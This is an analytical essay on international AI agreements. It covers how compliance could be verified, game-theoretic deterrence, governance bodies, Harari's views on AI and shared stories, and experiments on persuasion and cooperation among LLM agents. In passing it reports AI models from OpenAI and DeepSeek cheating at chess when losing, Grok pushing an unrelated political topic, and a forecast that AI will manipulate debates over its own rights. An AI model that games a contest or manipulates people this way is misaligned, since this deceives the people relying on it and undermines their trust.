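Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder. The model produces a lot of text and learns from the answers that score well. Producing that text uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions, so an inspector may struggle to tell training from serving customers.

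Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining six methods of checking compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If each method detected a violation 40 per cent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. But a determined government might defeat several at once by tampering with the equipment and frightening the staff. Baker and colleagues also say that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

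These designs are meant to answer the objection that China could not let outsiders see confidential models. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without seeing what the fingerprints were made from, and repeat parts of a training run in a sealed building from which nobody could take a copy. It is unknown whether either government would trust the seals.

Inspection could deter cheating without being perfect. In the race example with a 0.05 chance of disaster, a country always did better by racing than by holding back. It got 4 if both held back, 4.5 if it raced alone and 1.5 if both raced. Suppose inspectors discover a secret race with probability *q*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4.5(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q*, or 4.5 − 3*q*, which is less than 4 once *q* is above 1/6. Later discovery would not deter cheating, because the cheating country would already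 have won.

In the example, the only penalty for breaking the agreement is that the other country starts racing. The Montreal Protocol added trade restrictions, but the United States has less room to make a similar threat over chips because it already withholds its best ones from China. It could instead offer to sell them if China accepted inspections, as the Montreal Protocol offered money to poorer countries that joined.

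### What governments have set up so far

No existing institution could run such inspections. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. The panel's yearly report summarises evidence and does not tell governments what to do. A yearly report also seems slow given that, as Baerbock (2025) observed at the Dialogue's launch in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, changes that once took decades now happen in months.

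Chatham House adds that the UN cannot override governments on technology, and that its practice of deciding by consensus tends to produce agreements weak enough for everyone to accept. The panel could still be useful if it brought American and Chinese estimates of the danger closer together. Shared assessments helped protect the ozone layer, although they have done much less to limit climate change.

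Governments have also held a series of AI summits, beginning in Britain in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Several have since published their own rules, which they can change. In its rules, OpenAI says it will halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers of the red lines call hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but in their account of the summit they mention only a meeting they held there.

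The only binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how powerful a model may be.

The White House took a different approach on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed what it calls an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, some audits would be external, and the government was considering whether to make the accord binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord covers no Chinese company, and The Star's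 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both the accord and Trump's refusal to cooperate with China.

The firmest agreement on AI between the United States and China dates from 2024, when their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, and Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" in November, but neither has yet produced a published limit on AI models or a plan for inspections. More modestly, officials could use the channel to tell each other how likely they think a disaster is, so that neither government races because it wrongly thinks the other is unworried.

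### Waiting for a crisis, or spreading rules without a treaty

Chatham House thinks lasting rules may have to wait for a crisis, partly because governments increasingly disagree about basic facts and about who has the authority to settle them. Regulators also have far less money than AI companies. Britain's AI Safety Institute started with £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the big companies spend in a week.

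The ozone hole gives this view some support, since governments agreed to cut CFCs only after scientists had reported it. But by then the theory that CFCs damage ozone was a decade old, and diplomats already had a convention to build on. Governments facing an AI crisis would have much less to work with. It might also be hard to tell whose model was responsible, and two governments that blamed each other could respond by developing AI even faster. Harari's remark in the call for red lines is a more basic objection, because governments could not learn from a disaster if they did not survive it.

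Rules can also spread between countries without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to make one product that meets European rules than to make two versions. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Chatham House finds that it has not yet appeared in AI, and that many countries that might have copied the European Union's AI Act have turned away from strict regulation. However, most large AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out what they should do about transparency, safety and security. The code helps companies know what others expect of them.

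The Brussels effect probably suits rules about products better than limits on training, because a company that keeps a model out of Europe can still train it in Texas. To limit training, governments would need to control something every developer needs, and chips are the best candidate. The United States already leads a group called Pax Silica, which cooperates on the supply of chips and other technology. Chatham House notes that the group's members appeal to shared interests in security and profit, and put little emphasis on democratic values. They could refuse chips to any developer that broke agreed limits, even without much of a shared story. At present the group is more concerned with winning the AI race than with slowing it.

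### Where a story would help

Some limits on AI are simple enough for people to feel strongly about. "No machine may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" could become a taboo like the one on using such weapons, because anyone can understand it and a leader who broke it would face outrage. Governments also have their own reasons to keep control of their missiles. It is hard to imagine people protesting for a technical limit, such as a rule that no company's model may have a perplexity below 2. Such a limit has to rest on measurement and penalties, because moral conviction can't replace inspections, such as counting the chips in a warehouse.

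People's beliefs could still help the inspectors, because half of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people. An engineer is unlikely to report a secret project if she thinks it will save her country from a ruthless enemy, but she might if she thinks it endangers everybody, including her own children. That second belief is a claim about the world, and evidence about what models can do would make it more convincing.

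Stories also affect how good inspections have to be. If leaders believe that whoever wins the race will dominate the world, they may value racing alone at 9 instead of 5, before allowing for the risk of disaster. With a 0.05 chance of disaster, cheating is then worth 8.5 − 7*q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught. To deter cheating, inspectors need a 64 per cent chance of catching it instead of 17 per cent. A less frightening story about the rival could therefore make weak inspection good enough, but some inspection would still be needed, because without it a country would get 4.5 by cheating and 4 by keeping its word.

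## Language models as authors of shared stories

Until recently, only people could write the stories that make a rival country look more or less frightening. Harari expects AI to write most of them soon, and to write them better than people do. If strangers cooperate because they share stories, AI could then influence any cooperation people attempt, including attempts to limit AI.

### Harari's argument about words

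In *Nexus*, Harari argues that AI differs from the printing press and other earlier information technology because it can choose which texts to spread and compose new ones. His main example is Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when Facebook's algorithms, designed to keep people on the site, recommended posts that stirred up hatred of the Rohingya minority. People wrote those posts, but the algorithms chose which ones millions of others saw. Harari also imagines chains of computers with no person in between, in which one writes a false news story, another deletes it and a third sells shares because of it. He fears that a "Silicon Curtain" could leave people in America and China inside separate networks, with less and less in common.

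He gave a shorter version of this argument to political and business leaders at Davos in January 2026. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that soldiers can wield weapons, but building an army means convincing thousands of strangers to cooperate, which takes words. He argued that only humans could use words until a few years ago, but AI is now learning to use them better, so "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion.

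Harari's conclusion goes further than his argument supports, because words may be necessary for cooperation without giving power to whoever uses them best. The Turkana rule against cowardice works because age-mates beat cowards, and New START worked for as long as inspectors could look inside missiles. Better drafting by an AI does not make a treaty more binding on a government. Harari makes a stronger case when he says that AI is an agent, because an agent can also manage money, hire people and sue them.

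### Whether an AI should be a legal person

A legal person is anything that the law gives rights and duties of its own, such as the right to own property or go to court. Companies are legal persons, and so are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. Harari told the Davos audience that this had always been a legal fiction in practice, because human executives or trustees made the decisions, but that an AI could make them itself. He asked the leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, and what they would do if another country did so first. He urged them to decide quickly, because bots had acted as persons on social media for ten years before anyone asked whether they should.

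In early June, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a plan for "non-human corporations" that AI could run without human shareholders. Harari replied in the Financial Times, in an article that appeared in Italian as *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026). He agrees with Milei that the limited liability company was one of history's great inventions, but argues that chief executives fear ten years in prison more than bankruptcy, and that the threat of prison would not deter an AI. Harari cites an experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek often cheated at chess when they were losing. He also notes that the Dutch East India Company, Milei's example of a successful legal innovation, burned down Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled an empire from the city it built there.

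This objection concerns payoffs, and it would hold even if the AI never told anyone a story. A penalty deters only someone who stands to lose by it, so a company without people needs a person behind it who can pay. Argentina's bill partly meets this need. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The promoter's liability protects creditors only if the promoter has money, and it may do little about what the company does later. In late September, when the plan was still a bill, experts told the news agency EFE that it could turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (ABC Color, 2026).

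Harari also expects AIs to campaign for rights. According to ifeng's report *Harari: Resist Giving AI Rights Now* (2026), he said in an August podcast that AI would join the debate about its own status and manipulate it. He worries most about AI companions, because they spend hours a day with people and learn what moves them. Researchers can measure whether AI is that persuasive.

### Bedtime stories for AI agents

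Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, tested Harari's hypothesis on AI agents. They had copies of Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released in 2024, play a public-goods game for five rounds, usually in groups of four. Each agent received ten tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. In a group of four, each token contributed therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to the agent that gave it, but 1.5 to the group.

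| Agents that give all ten tokens | Each giver gets | Each agent that gives nothing gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | – | 60 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 21.25 | 55 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 13.75 | 45 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

Before the game, agents received a prompt containing a story that their mothers had supposedly read to them every night. Eight stories were about cooperation, including one about a turnip and one about an old man and his sons. For comparison, some agents received a nonsensical story, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing.

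When all four agents had the same prompt, groups with a cooperative story generally gave more than groups with nonsense or selfish instructions. The ranking of the stories stayed much the same in groups of 16 and 32. It also held when one member of a group of four always gave nothing, though the others then gave less. When each agent instead received one of the twelve prompts at random, cooperation fell and the agents with selfish instructions earned the most. Großmann and colleagues conclude that shared stories promote cooperation and different stories promote competition.

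The second half of that conclusion does not follow. The random draw included the selfish and nonsensical prompts, so a group of four had only about a one in five chance, (8/12)⁴, of getting all cooperative stories. The mixed groups therefore differed both in how cooperative their prompts were and in whether the prompts matched. The selfish agents' higher earnings are also unsurprising, because whoever gives least in this game always earns more than the rest of the group. A test that gave every agent a different cooperative story would settle the matter, but Großmann and colleagues leave it for future work.

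The matching stories also did not work in the way Harari describes. He holds that a story unites strangers because they know that they share it. The experiment did not test this, because in the published procedure no agent learns which story the others received. The story therefore could not give an agent a reason to expect anything of the others, and each agent simply became more generous.

The results are even weaker evidence about people. Großmann and colleagues warn against reading them as human-like priming, and point out that stories about teamwork are full of words about teamwork, which may be enough to change what a model writes next. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) also found that models behaved differently from people. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, they used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had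 cooperated more when they kept the same neighbours than when their partners changed. GPT-4 did the opposite, and GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the conditions.

Newer models are erratic too. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the researchers sometimes multiplied every payoff by the same number. This is like counting in cents instead of dollars and doesn't change the game, but the models' rates of cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

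### Conventions that arise without a story

AI agents can also settle on a shared rule without being given a story. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of at least 24. Both agents in a pair picked a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few meetings and no information about the larger group.

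At first the agents chose the same name only by luck. But a name that had just produced a match was a sensible choice for the next meeting, so any name that became slightly more common was more likely to produce another match. Before long nearly the whole group used one name. Groups settled on some names much more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference between them, so testing one agent would not have revealed what the group would do. A large enough minority that always used a different name could also get everyone else to switch to it.

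This is a convention in David Lewis's sense, and it supports the weak claim. The agents needed expectations about one another, which they formed from their own experience. Their problem was easy, though, because they all wanted to match and none could gain by cheating. Harari worries that AIs may come to run finance by rules no human understands. That looks more plausible after this experiment, since the agents arrived at their rule without anyone choosing it.

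### How far chatbots change political views

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims. The researchers used AI to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 of these claims from 0 to 100. About four in five scored above 50, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

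This is closer to Harari's point that fictions are easy to produce than to the strong claim, though he might take it as evidence for that claim. A model that has to supply thirty facts in ten minutes may run out of good ones, and its listener has no time to check. That does not show that the false claims were what persuaded the listener. Chatbots can also argue people out of false beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

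In nearly all such studies, researchers pay people to discuss a subject they did not choose. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot brought up universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally, and argued against each person's view of it. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

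| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views (standard deviations) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden arguments had little effect largely because the chatbot seldom had a chance to make them. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent never saw basic income mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, their views moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

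A company could make its chatbot raise a subject more often, but users would notice. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and this quickly became news. The experiment is therefore reassuring about secret campaigns on a single policy. It is less reassuring about companion chatbots that people confide in for years, or about subjects such as a foreign rival, which arouse stronger feelings than basic income does.

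Changing someone's mind is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information changed opinions most but was the least effective method for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

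### AI as a mediator

The best-known attempt to use AI to bring people together is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five, and discussed issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose a winner by a simulated vote. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

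People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and the AI did not check whether anyone's opinion rested on a mistake.

The voting rule would also need to change before rival countries could use such a system. If three members of a group prefer draft A and two prefer draft B, A wins however much the two dislike it. But a government that dislikes a draft treaty can refuse to sign. Suppose draft A has 95 per cent support in one country and 40 per cent in the other, while draft B has 70 and 60 per cent. A has the higher average, but only B has a majority in both countries. A mediator should therefore rank each draft by its support in the country that likes it less.

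Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, about 140 Israelis and Palestinians took part in online dialogues. AI helped turn their answers into joint statements, and the organisers favoured those with support on both sides. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each final statement, and the statements included demands to world leaders. The participants already worked for peace, so the result is only weak evidence of whether AI could reconcile the two publics. It does show that AI can help willing people on opposite sides of a violent conflict find words they agree on.

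Larger groups have used such tools on easier questions. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on one another's ideas for the area's future, and Google's AI sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had at least 80 per cent support. The AI revealed existing agreement, which can be valuable when people wrongly think their neighbours disagree with them.

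### Division or common ground

The evidence suggests a moderate risk that language models will divide people over an international agreement on AI. Hidden persuasion of a whole public seems harder than Harari fears. Open campaigning works better, and it is best at getting people to act on views they already hold. If supporters and opponents of a treaty both use it, each side will become more active without moving closer to the other. Mediation has shown promising results, but unlike campaigning, it requires both sides to agree to take part. Companies and political parties have obvious reasons to pay for campaigns, but it is less clear who would pay for mediation between Americans and Chinese.

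AI could do further damage by making public support easy to fake. In the earlier example, a rival's signature was informative only if an unworried rival was unlikely to sign. Similarly, a foreign government learns very little from a million messages supporting a treaty if one person with an AI could have sent them all. Harari proposes in *Nexus* that governments ban bots from posing as people. The ban is a good idea even if he is wrong about stories, because people who want to coordinate need to know how many others are really willing to do so.

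Researchers have mostly measured what people think about a policy, and sometimes whether they sign a petition or donate. In a race between two countries, restraint depends more on what each expects the other to do, which the persuasion experiments did not measure. A direct test would have Americans and Chinese play the prisoner's dilemma with one another before and after an AI helped them write a joint statement on AI safety, and again some months later. If the AI's help made them cooperate more and predict more accurately how often the others would cooperate, it would have done something more useful than give them a shared story.
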